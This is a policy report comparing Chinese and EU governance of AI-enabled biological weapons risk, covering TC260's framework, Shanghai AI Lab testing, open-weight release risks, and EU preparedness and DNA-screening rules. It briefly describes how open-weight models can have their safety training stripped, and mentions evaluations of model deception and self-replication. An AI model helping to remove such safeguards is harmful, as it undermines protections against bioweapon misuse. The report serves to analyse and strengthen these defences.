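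The guidelines set out ten principles that universities, companies and governments can use to write their own codes. Scientists should follow the law and ethical standards, look for risks at every stage of a project, train colleagues and consider how others could misuse their findings before publishing them. Institutions should provide the necessary oversight and support. The guidelines do not deal specifically with AI, though the principle on publication could easily apply to a university group about to release a biological design tool. There is no penalty for ignoring them. Their main value may be political, since Chinese and American institutions agreed on them while their governments were accusing each other over the origins of COVID-19.

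The Chinese government has made the guidelines part of its diplomacy. In November 2025 it promoted them in a white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, alongside its long-standing call for a legally binding way to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. The white paper discusses AI mainly as a military technology that humans must keep under control, and largely separately from biological weapons. China's AI Safety Governance Framework connects the two more directly.

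## China's AI Safety Governance Framework and its standards

The AI Safety Governance Framework is a voluntary technical document that lists the dangers of AI and recommends countermeasures. China's cybersecurity standards committee published the first version on 9 September 2024 and revised it in September 2025 and September 2026. The first two versions link AI directly to biological weapons, which the Biosecurity Law and the 2025 arms control white paper do not.

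### Who wrote it and what force it has

The committee, National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), writes many of China's technical standards for AI and works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The CAC guided the project, and the national computer emergency response centre organised the drafting of version 2.0. Contributors included universities, research laboratories and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei, according to Sheehan and Singer's 2025 Carnegie Endowment analysis, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. Some companies that would have to follow any later rules therefore helped write the document.

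The framework is not legally binding. Sheehan and Singer compare it to NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, but they expect China to turn its version into technical standards and regulation much faster. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC did not rush to write more binding law after issuing rules on generative AI, and it uses the yearly updates to keep its influence in the meantime.

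China qualifies on the first of the five measures, official recognition of the threat, because a body under the national AI regulator has connected AI with biological weapons in the framework, an official policy document. This measure doesn't require legal force.

### Biological weapons in versions 1.0 and 2.0

The official English text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists biological weapons as an example of the misuse of dual-use technology, alongside nuclear weapons, chemical weapons, missiles and cyber weapons. The committee wrote that AI could greatly lower the skill non-experts need to design, make, obtain and use such weapons.

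In version 2.0 the committee described the danger as a loss of control over knowledge. It explained that developers train models on very broad collections of text, which may include the basic science behind these weapons. Some systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they look up documents to answer questions. Extremists or terrorists could exploit both, according to the passages China Daily quoted.

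| | Version 1.0 (September 2024) | Version 2.0 (September 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Danger | AI lowers the skill that non-experts need to make and use biological weapons | Society loses control over knowledge of biological weapons |
| Who might misuse AI | Non-experts | Extremists and terrorists |
| Countermeasures | Exclude sensitive data from training; trace how people use AI systems; remove features that people might abuse | Exclude sensitive data from training, among other measures |
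| Grading of risks | None | Five levels |

In its most specific countermeasure, TC260 asks developers to exclude sensitive data in high-risk fields such as nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from training. Version 2.0 keeps this measure in nearly the same words. Version 1.0 does not define "sensitive". A weapons manual is easy to classify, but a published study of how a virus spreads between animals is much harder, because vaccine researchers need it too. Makers of biological design tools would find the line harder still to draw, since their models are trained on biological sequences.

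Leaving data out of training also addresses only part of the danger described in 2025. TC260 named retrieval as a route to misuse, and a model that can retrieve documents may find the missing information elsewhere.

The other important addition in 2025 was TC260's scheme for grading risk at five levels. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, translates these as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious in its summary, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The level depends on where people use the system, how intelligent it is and how many people it reaches. TC260 asked sector regulators to adapt the scheme to their own fields.

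These factors suit a medical chatbot with millions of users better than a biological design tool. A few hundred specialists might use such a tool, so it would rate low on scale, although one of them could do great harm with it. A health or science regulator would have to give much more weight to the field of use to put the tool in a high category.

### Version 3.0

TC260 released version 3.0 of the framework on 14 September 2026 at the opening of the national cybersecurity week. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the committee updated its classification of risks and adjusted the countermeasures to match. The announcement does not mention biology or weapons.

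Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, told China Daily in *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the new version paid closer attention to AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and to robots and other AI systems with physical bodies. It also calls for better safety management of open-source models. Wen said the framework was not mandatory but that regulators might use it as a benchmark when they supervise AI products. If he described the priorities correctly, the committee in 2026 focused mainly on what agents do, as many governments did after that summer's hacking incidents.

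### From framework to standards to binding rules

A Chinese framework can gain force in two steps. First, TC260 turns a general recommendation into a technical standard with specific requirements. Then regulators rely on the standard when approving or inspecting products, or the government makes it mandatory.

TC260 has moved quickly to develop standards for the framework. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, it published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry the framework out. By October 2025, standards for labelling AI-generated content were finished and in effect. Ten days after version 2.0 appeared, the committee invited organisations to help draft a national standard for classifying and grading AI risks. In January 2026 it circulated a draft guide to the safe use of AI applications, *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), whose drafters included banks, cloud companies and the health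 ministry's statistics centre.

The second step is under way for AI agents. The CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy on agents in May 2026, and the government has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for their safety, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Brian Tse, founder of the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, said it would be the first such standard in the world.

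The standards give biological misuse much less attention. The clearest mention in a finished standards document came before the framework, in the basic security requirements for generative AI services that TC260 issued in February 2024. Under these requirements, providers were to pay attention to the risk that people could use AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. This was a general caution, and the document's detailed list of risks to test for covered other matters, such as banned political content, discrimination and violations of personal rights. None of the later standards described above takes biological misuse as its main subject, though the grading standard could cover it if the drafters follow version 2.0 closely.

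The binding rules have much the same priorities. Sheehan and Singer conclude that control over politically sensitive content has mainly driven China's binding AI regulation, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. Version 1.0 of the voluntary framework also encourages companies to screen training data and outputs for material at odds with socialist ideology, according to DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024).

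Content control has nevertheless given China a power over AI releases that the United States and Britain lack. DLA Piper wrote in 2024 that Chinese authorities must assess and approve AI systems before they reach the market. Officials can therefore stop a release, which the British AI Security Institute cannot do, but their assessment concentrates on speech. China does not yet meet the measure on legal duties for AI developers because its binding rules don't plainly cover help with weapons of mass destruction.

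### The Shanghai framework and its biological tests

The most detailed Chinese work on biological thresholds comes from outside the standards system. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute that also builds its own models, wrote the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI. They published a second version in July 2026. Its version numbers are unrelated to TC260's. The framework is advice to developers and has no legal force.

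The Shanghai framework divides risk management into six stages: identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing risks, evaluating them, reducing them and governing the whole process. A red line marks an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is an early warning that should lead to stronger safeguards. Biological threats have separate lines from chemical harm, hacking, manipulation and loss of control.

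A developer judges a model's risk by considering its abilities, who might misuse it and the setting in which they would use it. For a biological threat, the developer would ask whether the model can supply a skill whose absence would otherwise stop an attempt, such as troubleshooting laboratory work, and whether the model is open to the public or only to vetted scientists. Models below the yellow line are in the green zone and need only ordinary precautions. Those in the yellow zone need measures such as identity checks on users and filters on questions and answers. A model in the red zone should not be released until the developer has reduced the risk.

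In July 2025 the laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which reports tests of leading models in seven areas of risk. The researchers found no model past a red line, and none past the yellow line in hacking or automated AI research. In biology and chemistry, they could not rule out that most of the models were already in the yellow zone, according to the paper's abstract. They wrote that firmer claims would need detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment.

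The Shanghai researchers did not show that the models would help anyone make a weapon, but their finding resembles the judgement that led OpenAI and Anthropic to add safeguards in 2025. Those companies could act on their own findings, whereas the researchers had no authority over the developers whose models they tested.

The laboratory's next public report, version 1.5 of the same study, assessed hacking, persuasion, deception, automated AI research and self-replication, but not biology (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*). When it was published in February 2026, the laboratory's most recent biological results were still those from July 2025, in a field where models change every few months.

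China can partly claim to have state testing of AI models. A publicly backed institute has run biological tests on models and published the results, but it does this as a research laboratory, not as a government evaluator with a standing task of testing new models.

Other state-linked testing has focused on different risks. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, released a report on AI safety and an evaluation of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. The academy rated nine of the models a medium risk and two a high risk for producing faulty or malicious code. According to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, the report did not cover chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, although the academy's president had publicly stressed their importance. The academy observed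 that Chinese evaluations focus more on compliance with domestic laws and values, while foreign ones focus more on frontier risks and malicious intent.

### What Chinese developers disclose

Chinese companies publish little about whether their models could help someone cause biological harm. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the American evaluation organisation METR, listed twelve developers that had published a policy for managing severe risks from their most advanced models. The list includes companies from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, but none from mainland China. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (November 2025) covered DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud but showed published frameworks only for five American developers. A company may still test for biological risks without saying so, but outsiders then cannot learn which result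 would make it delay a release.

Industry bodies have tried to fill the gap with joint pledges. At the World AI Conference in July 2025, several institutions led by the telecommunications academy issued Chinese AI safety commitments. According to the technology site IT之家, these updated a December 2024 version by adding a promise to guard against frontier risks. The academy said it would work with the signatories on disclosure and testing. This work could eventually produce public test results on biological risk, but signatories face no legal penalty if they publish nothing.

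Z.ai has gone further than most of its competitors. When it released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it cited dual-use risks and let vetted security partners evaluate the model first. It then widened access, and published the full weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model) only after finishing its safety evaluations. Its choice of security partners suggests that the company worried about hacking at least as much as biology. Z.ai and Concordia AI have since written a framework for open-weight releases. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a companion to the Shanghai framework.

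### How open weights limit later control

Many leading Chinese developers release open-weight models. Tse and colleagues explain that this weakens every later safeguard, because the developer cannot withdraw a published model or see what people do with it. A skilled team can remove the model's safety training and publish the altered copy for people without that skill to use. Identity checks and filters, the main precautions for a model in the yellow zone, don't help either, because users no longer go through the developer's service.

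They recommend acting before release. A developer should test a model after modifying it as a determined attacker might, and should treat the same level of ability as more dangerous in an open model than in a closed one. While testing continues, the developer can still share a risky model with vetted researchers or run it on its own servers. If the developer learns only after publication that a model is too dangerous, it has to rely on others, such as the websites that host copies.

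Tracing how people use a system, one of TC260's original countermeasures, becomes almost impossible once they run it on their own computers. Another, leaving dangerous data out of training, works much better because removing a model's refusals doesn't restore knowledge it never had. Tse and colleagues report that models trained on filtered data resist harmful modification far better than models that developers corrected after training. They don't regard filtering as a complete defence, because people can supply the missing information when they use the model.

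Tse and colleagues also argue that the acceptable level of risk depends on how well society could withstand misuse, citing compulsory checks on DNA orders as an example of protection. By that reasoning, China's lack of a screening rule is a reason for more caution about releasing biologically capable open models. The lack of such rules in countries without AI developers is also a reason, because people there can download the models too.

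Open release has some safety advantages. Independent researchers can study a model without the company's permission, and laboratories in poorer countries can adapt it for local needs. Tse and colleagues argue that an open model poses little extra risk if it adds nothing to what people can already obtain cheaply, but they find that most evaluations don't make that comparison systematically. As a result, a Chinese developer can rarely show outsiders that its model adds little risk.

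### A working plan or diplomacy?

Some evidence suggests that the TC260 framework is meant largely for foreign readers. The committee presented version 1.0 as a way to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China launched in 2023, and published official English translations of the first two versions. An expert quoted in China Daily said version 2.0 offered a Chinese solution to global AI governance. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reported that a foreign ministry spokesman cited version 3.0 on 15 September 2026, the day after it came out, while answering questions about American researchers' warnings on AI.

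Sheehan and Singer think the framework's main audience is domestic. They point out that the CAC released version 2.0 at its own cybersecurity week rather than waiting a week for the UN General Assembly. China took a different AI initiative to the UN. The framework has also had detailed follow-up that a document written only for show would not need. Labelling standards came after version 1.0, and work on the grading standard began within days of version 2.0.

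The domestic reading is more convincing for the framework as a whole, but the evidence for it is much thinner in the case of the passages on biological weapons. The finished standards that Sheehan and Singer cite concern labels on generated content, which is close to the government's established interest in controlling information. The biological passages have not led to a comparable standard, and the telecommunications academy, which is influential in writing AI standards, left the subject out of its 2025 report.

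Yet those passages don't look like mere diplomacy either. The arms control white paper of November 2025 would have been an obvious place to show foreign governments that China worried about AI and biological weapons. It warned about AI and dual-use chemicals, but its section on biology mentioned no danger from AI. The newsletter AI Safety in China suggests that this was because the government wanted to highlight a workshop on AI and chemicals it had recently co-hosted, and notes that Chinese official bodies have raised AI-related biological risks elsewhere.

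Chinese scholars have shown more interest in AI-enabled biological risk than ministries have. Xiao Xi of Jilin University warned in a journal essay that people could use models stripped of their safety training for bioterrorism, and called for stronger cooperation through the UN. A Tsinghua University report, *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (2026), examines how terrorists and criminal groups might misuse AI and what governments could do at home and abroad. The report grew partly out of talks with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank.

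The legal scholar Zhou Hui wants a comprehensive AI law and wants the central government to have the power to suspend the most dangerous AI work. The legislature does not seem to consider such a law urgent, and Zhou acknowledges that legal scholars disagree about whether China needs one. The CAC could impose a binding duty on biological misuse sooner by adding biological tests to the assessment it already requires before a model reaches the public.

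## The Niinistö report and the EU Preparedness Union Strategy

The European Union addressed the link between AI and biological weapons in its planning for wars, disasters and epidemics, whereas China's standards committee did so in a framework about AI. Sauli Niinistö, a former president of Finland, warned about the link in a report in October 2024. The European Commission, the EU's executive, left the warning out of its main preparedness strategy in March 2025, then included a version of it that July in a strategy for vaccines and medicines. None of these documents is a law, and the EU's 27 member states keep most of the power over health and security.

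### Niinistö's task and his warning

On 20 March 2024 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced that she and Josep Borrell, then the EU's foreign policy chief, had asked Niinistö to report on Europe's civilian and military preparedness. The main reason was Russia's war against Ukraine, which von der Leyen said had destroyed the illusions that peace was permanent and that Europe was doing enough for its own security (*Press statement by President von der Leyen with former Finnish President Niinistö*, 2024).

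Niinistö's brief for *Safer Together* (2024) was to analyse present and future risks, bring preparedness into every area of policy, coordinate civilian and military capabilities, plan cooperation with companies and international partners, and suggest how to make the public more resilient. It did not single out biology or AI.

Niinistö published the 165-page report on 30 October 2024. It contains around 80 recommendations, according to the European Commission's *Strengthening Europe’s civil and military preparedness and readiness*. He took his approach from Finland, which plans for all kinds of crises together, from power cuts to invasion.

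The Centre for Future Generations' *Priorities to uphold European biosecurity in 2025*, a joint briefing by five policy organisations, quotes two of Niinistö's warnings about biology. In the first, he wrote that another pandemic was possible partly because of "accelerating biotechnological innovation facilitating the development of synthetic pathogens". In the second, he wrote that new biotechnology, aided by AI systems, was creating risks of "weaponisation by State or non-State actors". His wording concerns what AI adds to biotechnology, so it fits biological design tools better than chatbots.

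Elsewhere in the report, he treated AI as something Europe should build. He recommended that the Commission include defence and "dual-use" considerations in its AI and quantum computing research to reduce Europe's dependence on others, according to the Kyiv Polytechnic Institute's *EU should strengthen dual-use research and innovation, high profile report says*. "Dual-use" here refers to technology with both civilian and military uses, not risky biology, so this recommendation is not a biosecurity measure.

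Critics found the report cautious. Sitra, the Finnish innovation fund, observed in *President Niinistö’s security report overlooks the following three tensions* that Niinistö concentrated on the present and the medium term, although he did consider pandemics. That is a limitation for AI-enabled biological risk, which depends on what future AI systems can do. In *The Niinistö report on preparedness*, Iso-Markku and Helwig (2024) attributed the caution to politics, since preparedness touches national sovereignty and member states could block bold plans. Niinistö proposed spending 20% of the EU budget on security and preparedness, but they pointed out that he did not say how to pay for urgent needs.

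### The Preparedness Union Strategy

The European Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief published the *European Preparedness Union Strategy* on 26 March 2025. It builds expressly on Niinistö's report and sets out 30 key actions. Its first principle is an all-hazards approach, under which the EU would build shared systems for warning, supplies and coordination that work in any crisis, natural or human-caused, instead of writing a separate plan for each danger.

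The Commission did not mention AI, biotechnology or engineered pathogens in the strategy, and it mentioned CBRN threats twice. Under action 9, on stockpiling, it promised a separate strategy on medical countermeasures (vaccines, treatments, diagnostic tests and protective equipment) that would cover CBRN threats. Under action 26, it promised to maintain, and perhaps enlarge, the CBRN equipment in rescEU, the EU's shared emergency reserve. The EU had already announced its first stock dedicated to CBRN equipment in January 2023, with antidotes, vaccines, medical devices and money for training (IEU Monitoring, 2023).

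The strategy's closest reference to AI is "emerging disruptive technologies", which action 29 lists as a subject for talks with NATO. Biology appears mainly as a source of materials that could replace imports. The Commission also promised a centre of expertise on research security, but it cited foreign interference as the reason and did not mention dangerous experiments. A European Union factsheet, *EU Preparedness Union Strategy* (2025), lists pandemics under human-induced disasters, alongside industrial accidents and technological failures. An engineered outbreak would fit this category, which is broad enough to cover almost any accident.

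AI-enabled biological risk could still enter the strategy through its foresight work. The Commission conceded that the EU made too little use of foresight and mostly reacted to crises. It promised a comprehensive assessment of risks and threats, based on scientific analysis, early-warning data and intelligence from member states, and a "crisis dashboard" to combine existing alerts for decision-makers. The strategy's action plan, the European Commission's *Preparedness Union Strategy* (2025), lists 63 actions with target years, including 2026 for the assessment. None concerns AI, engineered biology or a CBRN plan, so whether the strategy covers AI-designed pathogens depends largely on what officials include in the assessment.

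### AI in the medical countermeasures strategy

The European Commission published the promised health strategy, *Preparing the EU for the next health crisis*, on 9 July 2025. It ranks four kinds of threat as most urgent: viruses that could cause a pandemic, viruses spread by insects or animals, drug-resistant infections, and threats from armed conflict and CBRN agents. Under the fourth, the Commission describes a risk of states and others using "biological or AI-powered capabilities to design novel molecules and bioweapons".

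With this sentence, the EU meets the criterion for official recognition, because the Commission put Niinistö's concern into its own policy. His warning alone did not count, since he was an outside adviser. The Commission gave the concern only one sentence, though, and wrote much more about how AI can help.

| Document | AI as a source of biological danger | Other references to AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
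| Niinistö report, October 2024 | Yes, through biotechnology that AI makes more powerful | A technology for civilian and military research |
| Preparedness Union Strategy and action plan, March 2025 | No | None |
| Medical countermeasures strategy, July 2025 | Yes, in the design of new molecules and weapons | A tool for detecting threats, finding medicines and running clinical trials |

The main detection tool is ATHINA, an information system that the Commission uses to decide which medical countermeasures a threat requires. Its first modules began operating in 2025. It combines public health and supply data, and the Commission plans to add AI to model how threats might develop.

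### HERA and the money

The Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Authority (HERA) does most of this work by buying, stockpiling and funding medical products. The European Commission created it in 2021, after COVID-19 had exposed shortages of vaccines and protective equipment. HERA is a department of the Commission and has no power to regulate laboratories or AI companies. A Commission review credited it with clear benefits in joint purchasing and stockpiling, and with work beyond COVID-19 such as supplying mpox vaccines and setting up a global wastewater surveillance system.

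The July 2025 strategy gives HERA and its partners a long list of projects. These are the ones most relevant to an engineered pathogen.

| Project | Purpose | Money or capacity | Target date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HERA Invest | Venture loans to small companies developing medical countermeasures | €200 million, double its earlier size | 2027 |
| European Vaccine Hub | A first experimental vaccine within four months of a new threat | €102 million over four years | Launched in 2025 |
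| EU FAB | Factories on standby to make vaccines | 325 million doses | Possible expansion in 2026 |
| Wastewater sentinel systems | Early signs of outbreaks at airports and other sites | No figure given | 2026 |
| European Therapeutics Hub | Antivirals and antibodies that work against many viruses | No figure given | 2027 |
| Medifence | Detection and treatment for CBRN and armed conflict threats | No figure given | 2025 or 2026 |

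Medifence comes closest to a response to AI-designed weapons. The Commission wants it to support sensors and sequencing tools that can identify known and novel agents, and research platforms for designing antitoxins against new ones. The strategy gives no budget for Medifence and two different dates, 2026 in the main text and 2025 in a summary of actions. The Commission said Medifence would complement a new CBRN Preparedness and Response Action Plan, but gave no date or budget for that plan.

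An earlier case gives some idea of how long such work takes. In June 2018 German police stopped a planned attack in Cologne with ricin, a plant toxin that had no antidote at the time. After the plot exposed this gap, EU programmes supported a candidate antidote, which would help whether or not an attacker used AI. rescEU now holds stocks of it. The Commission reported this success in a strategy published seven years after the plot.

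Money for these projects comes from several programmes, including Horizon Europe for research, EU4Health and the European Defence Fund. The Commission admitted that this fragmentation slows development, and promised a single entry point for developers. *EU Unprepared for Crises* (2025), from the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, warned that preparedness would be short of money in the coming years and urged governments to consider this when negotiating the 2028–2034 EU budget. None of this spending meets the measure for dedicated money or institutions, because it all goes to pandemic preparedness or CBRN defence in general and none has AI-enabled biological risk as its stated purpose.

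### Why the EU coordinates and rarely commands

Under the EU treaties, national security is the sole responsibility of each member state. In public health, the EU mainly supports and complements national policy, and member states organise their own health care. The Commission wrote in the Preparedness Union Strategy that "Member States remain the primary actors" in civil protection, preparedness and crisis response.

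Suppose hospitals in one city began seeing patients with an unfamiliar infection. The country's own laboratories would identify it, its government would decide on restrictions, and its police and intelligence services would investigate whether somebody had released it. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control, an EU agency, would assess the threat to other countries. HERA could help buy treatments, and the EU's emergency centre could send supplies. The Commission can formally recognise a public health emergency, but national ministers, meeting in the Council of the EU, decide whether to activate the EU's emergency powers over medical supplies.

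The same division affects planning. The risk assessment relies partly on intelligence that governments choose to share. The wastewater sentinel systems are voluntary, as are joint purchasing and RAMP UP, a planned network of manufacturers that would raise production in a crisis. Still, 38 countries, including some outside the EU, have used joint purchasing.

The EU can impose binding rules more easily when it regulates the environment or goods and services sold across borders. Its 2024 wastewater directive requires member states to monitor sewage for signs of disease. Its power over the single market is the basis for the AI Act's duties on developers and for the Commission's proposal on synthetic DNA screening.

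The Commission has limited powers, so its preparedness strategy relies heavily on guidelines, networks and exercises. Those limits don't explain why the strategy omits AI, because the Commission can identify a risk without legal authority.

### Does an all-hazards plan cover what it does not name?

The best argument for the Commission's approach is that most defences against disease work whatever the cause. Doctors will rarely know at first whether a new virus came from an animal, a laboratory accident or an attacker, and a spare vaccine factory is useful in each case. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, recommends investing in early detection, rapid response and ways to stop transmission that would contain outbreaks "regardless of their origin". A general plan also needs less rewriting as technology changes. The Commission did name AI four months later, in a strategy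 written under the same all-hazards principle.

The counterargument is that if a threat is not named, no one is made responsible for it and it gets no budget. The Commission's action plan supports this, because it sets out specific measures for some threats. A European alert system for cyberattacks, which the strategy names repeatedly, is due in 2026. Disinformation has a monitoring programme, and a "space shield" against threats to satellites is due in 2027. The plan has no comparable action on AI and pathogens that an official could cite when asking for staff.

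I find the all-hazards argument convincing for treatment and much weaker for prevention. An antiviral's effect doesn't depend on who designed the virus, but general preparedness doesn't include checking DNA orders, testing AI models or reviewing risky research unless somebody decides to do each of them. Even detection depends partly on what officials expect. A test for one known virus can miss an unfamiliar one, while metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample.

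The July 2025 strategy mentions AI-designed weapons but makes no one responsible for preventing them. That same month, the Berlin policy institute GPPi (2025) argued that Germany and Europe needed to act more deliberately on the security risks of biotechnology, including the intentional design of enhanced pathogens.

The joint briefing from the Centre for Future Generations proposes more specific remedies. It calls for a permanent expert group inside the Commission to follow biosecurity and AI, an updated CBRN action plan, and new guidelines on dual-use research to replace the 2019 ones. It also wants the EU to fund risky pathogen research only in laboratories that meet biosecurity standards, and to require risk assessments from makers of biological AI tools. Requiring those assessments would need a law. The Commission could appoint the expert group itself, and it has considerable influence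 over the conditions on EU research grants. The American government also controls risky research through grant conditions.

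## The EU life sciences strategy and the proposed Biotech Act

The European Commission has more power over trade than over health care or national security, and companies sell synthetic DNA across borders. In December 2025 the Commission used its power over trade to propose the European Biotech Act, which would require suppliers throughout the EU to check who wants to buy dangerous genetic sequences. The act would also create a group of scientists to monitor AI models in biology. Most of the proposal is meant to help European biotechnology companies grow. It was still a proposal in October 2026.

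### A strategy for growth

The Act belongs to the Commission's life sciences strategy of July 2025, which aims to make the EU "the world's most attractive place for life sciences by 2030". The strategy set aside €350 million for sustainable innovations, more efficient biomanufacturing and the bioeconomy (economic activity based on biology and biotechnology), according to the trade news site Green Queen's *EU Parliament Votes to Make Biotech A Strategic Priority*. In its proposal for the law, *European Biotech Act* (2025), the Commission wrote that it had presented the Act as a central way to strengthen the sector, simplify procedures and make Europe more competitive, a description that does not mention misuse.

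On 10 July 2025 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on biotechnology by 494 votes to 83, with 71 abstentions, according to its *Future of the EU biotechnology and biomanufacturing sector*. The underlying report called for strong biosecurity safeguards, responsible access to synthetic biology tools and closer monitoring of risks, according to European Interest's *MEPs’ advocate to strengthen EU biotech and biomanufacturing sectors*. Most of the report's other requests concerned simpler procedures and investment.

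The Commission put growth first because health biotechnology attracts far less investment in the EU than in the United States. It reports that between 2015 and June 2025, investors put around €219 billion of venture capital into the sector in the United States, compared with €25 billion in the EU. It also reports that over six years, 66 of the 67 EU biotechnology companies that went public listed outside the EU.

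The proposed Biotech Act has seven groups of measures. Six cover strategic projects, investment, biosimilars (near-copies of biological medicines), the use of AI, rules for novel products, and simpler procedures in areas such as clinical trials and food safety. The other covers misuse and biodefence and takes up about eight of the proposal's 172 pages.

The proposed Act's provisions on AI could work against its provisions on misuse. The Commission wants to support projects that clean up and share biological data to help researchers and companies train better models. The same data could also make biological design tools more capable, including those the new group of scientists would have to monitor. Under Article 16, projects that receive EU money would have to consider necessary security safeguards when setting access rules.

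### Why the Commission wants one rule

The Commission's main argument is that national rules on screening differ or don't exist, which it says raises compliance costs, makes competition unfair and weakens prevention. A supplier that sells in several countries, for example, may have to meet different requirements in each.

This argument suits the EU's power over the single market, and the Commission based the proposal partly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which grants that power. It chose a regulation because it thought that only rules that apply directly in every member state would be uniform enough to prevent misuse.

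The European Commission offered fairly thin evidence of the problem. It named no member state whose rules diverge and did not say how many suppliers screen. It relied partly on a call for evidence in May and June 2025, which drew 222 contributions, and a public consultation that closed on 10 November, which drew 359 more. In the call for evidence, universities, research institutes and non-governmental organisations complained that voluntary systems made screening inconsistent. In the consultation, respondents chose four main challenges for biotechnology in defence and security, with between 42.3% and 51.5% agreeing with each. One was threats to biosecurity and biosafety, including misuse. The Commission also reported that companies, including small ones, had asked for a common framework.

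The Commission also cited AI as a reason to act, writing that advances in synthetic biology and genome editing, coupled with AI, make misuse "faster, cheaper, and more accessible". It recognised that general-purpose models may widen access and that biological design tools may help create more dangerous threats. This goes well beyond the single sentence on AI-designed weapons in the medical countermeasures strategy five months earlier.

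### Products of concern

The biosecurity rules would apply only to "biotechnology products of concern", the Commission's term for a limited set of products with significant potential for misuse. Annex I to the Act would list them. The Commission's examples were certain sequences of concern and benchtop machines that can make them. Authorised medicines that contain genetic material would not need the customer check, because regulators have already assessed them, but a synthetic sequence sold on its own would need it.

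Under Article 43, only people or organisations with a legitimate need could receive listed products, bring them into the EU or use them. The same condition would apply when a European supplier sells to a customer outside the EU. The Commission doesn't want the general public to obtain listed products.

Article 43 would let the Commission change the list by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, without a new law. It could add or remove categories, adjust thresholds and set technical parameters. The Commission would first have to consult experts from the member states. Parliament and the Council would then each have two months to object, and either could extend that period by another two. The power would last for five years and renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposed the renewal.

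Businesses that make listed products available on the EU market, including through online marketplaces, would have to check their customers. The same duty would apply to universities, laboratories and individual researchers who pass such products on. Sharing with someone employed by the same organisation would be exempt.

### One order, step by step

The Act's operative articles on misuse only indirectly require suppliers to compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences. Suppliers must check customers who order listed sequences, so they first have to identify those orders. Unlike the new American policy, the articles do not require suppliers to use screening software that a public body has verified.

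Under Article 44, the supplier checks the customer by asking for proof of identity, the researcher's affiliation, documents showing that the university is genuine, and the intended use. It also asks for any authorisations or biosafety approvals that apply to the work. The supplier then weighs this information against the researcher's background and publications, the university's facilities and any earlier incidents or refused orders.

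An established virology group should easily pass a check of legitimate need. A new company without publications might have more trouble, and two suppliers could reach different conclusions about it, because Article 44 lists factors to consider and leaves the judgement to the seller. The Commission could issue guidance on assessing legitimate need but would not have to.

If the supplier is satisfied, it records the order and the quantity, ships the DNA and keeps the record for three years. It can skip the checks on a later order if it has done an equivalent check on the same customer within the past five years and the new order is not significantly different. The two periods are mismatched, so a supplier could rely on a four-year-old check after discarding the record of the order that prompted it.

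The warning signs in Article 46 include a request to send DNA to a home address, an unusual payment method and a stated use that doesn't match the customer's job. A supplier that finds an order suspicious must refuse it and report it within 24 hours, if possible with the customer's identity and the reasons for suspicion. Suppliers must also report suspicious attempts that never become sales.

The report should go to the national contact point of the country "where the transaction was concluded or attempted". For an online order from Portugal to Germany, that could arguably be either country. The contact point must belong to the police or inspection authorities or have direct links to them.

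The Act would not set up a shared register of refused customers. A supplier would have to consider another company's refusal of an order only if it knew about it. Member states would have to organise regular exchanges between suppliers, the police and inspectors, which might spread a warning, though perhaps not quickly enough to stop a second order.

### Benchtop machines

A university with its own synthesiser can make DNA without placing an order. To address this, the Commission would treat machines able to make listed sequences as products of concern, so sellers would have to check buyers. Article 45 would also require every benchtop machine made available in the EU to have a built-in mechanism to screen for listed sequences.

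The article would also bar manufacturers from storing the database of dangerous sequences on a machine in unencrypted form or in a form that users could extract. Someone planning misuse could otherwise use the database to identify dangerous sequences.

Unlike the American policy, Article 45 doesn't require the machine to refuse a job. The Commission could fill this gap with guidance, but it would not be binding. The article also sets no deadline for adding screening to machines that laboratories already own.

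### Who would enforce it

The 27 member states would do most of the enforcement, as they do for much EU law. The proposal divides the work among five kinds of body.

| Body | Main role |
| --- | --- |
| National contact point | Receives reports of suspicious orders |
| National inspection authority | Requests records, inspects sites, makes test purchases and runs exercises |
| European Commission | Requests records to monitor national enforcement, runs training exercises and issues guidance |
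| European Health Biotechnology Steering Group | Brings together member states to exchange information on enforcement |
| Advisory Group on Biosecurity | Gives scientific advice, including on the list of products and on AI models |

Test purchases are particularly useful because they show whether staff follow the company's procedures. Member states would also have to arrange audits that focus on the riskiest businesses and test whether their customer checks work. They would have to train police, first responders and customs officers to recognise listed products.

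Each member state would write its own rules on penalties, which Article 51 requires to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". It could fine a business up to 5% of its annual worldwide turnover for breaking the rules intentionally or through negligence, but the article sets no minimum. A country that inspects rarely or fines lightly could still become the cheapest place for a careless supplier to operate, which is the problem the Commission wants to solve.

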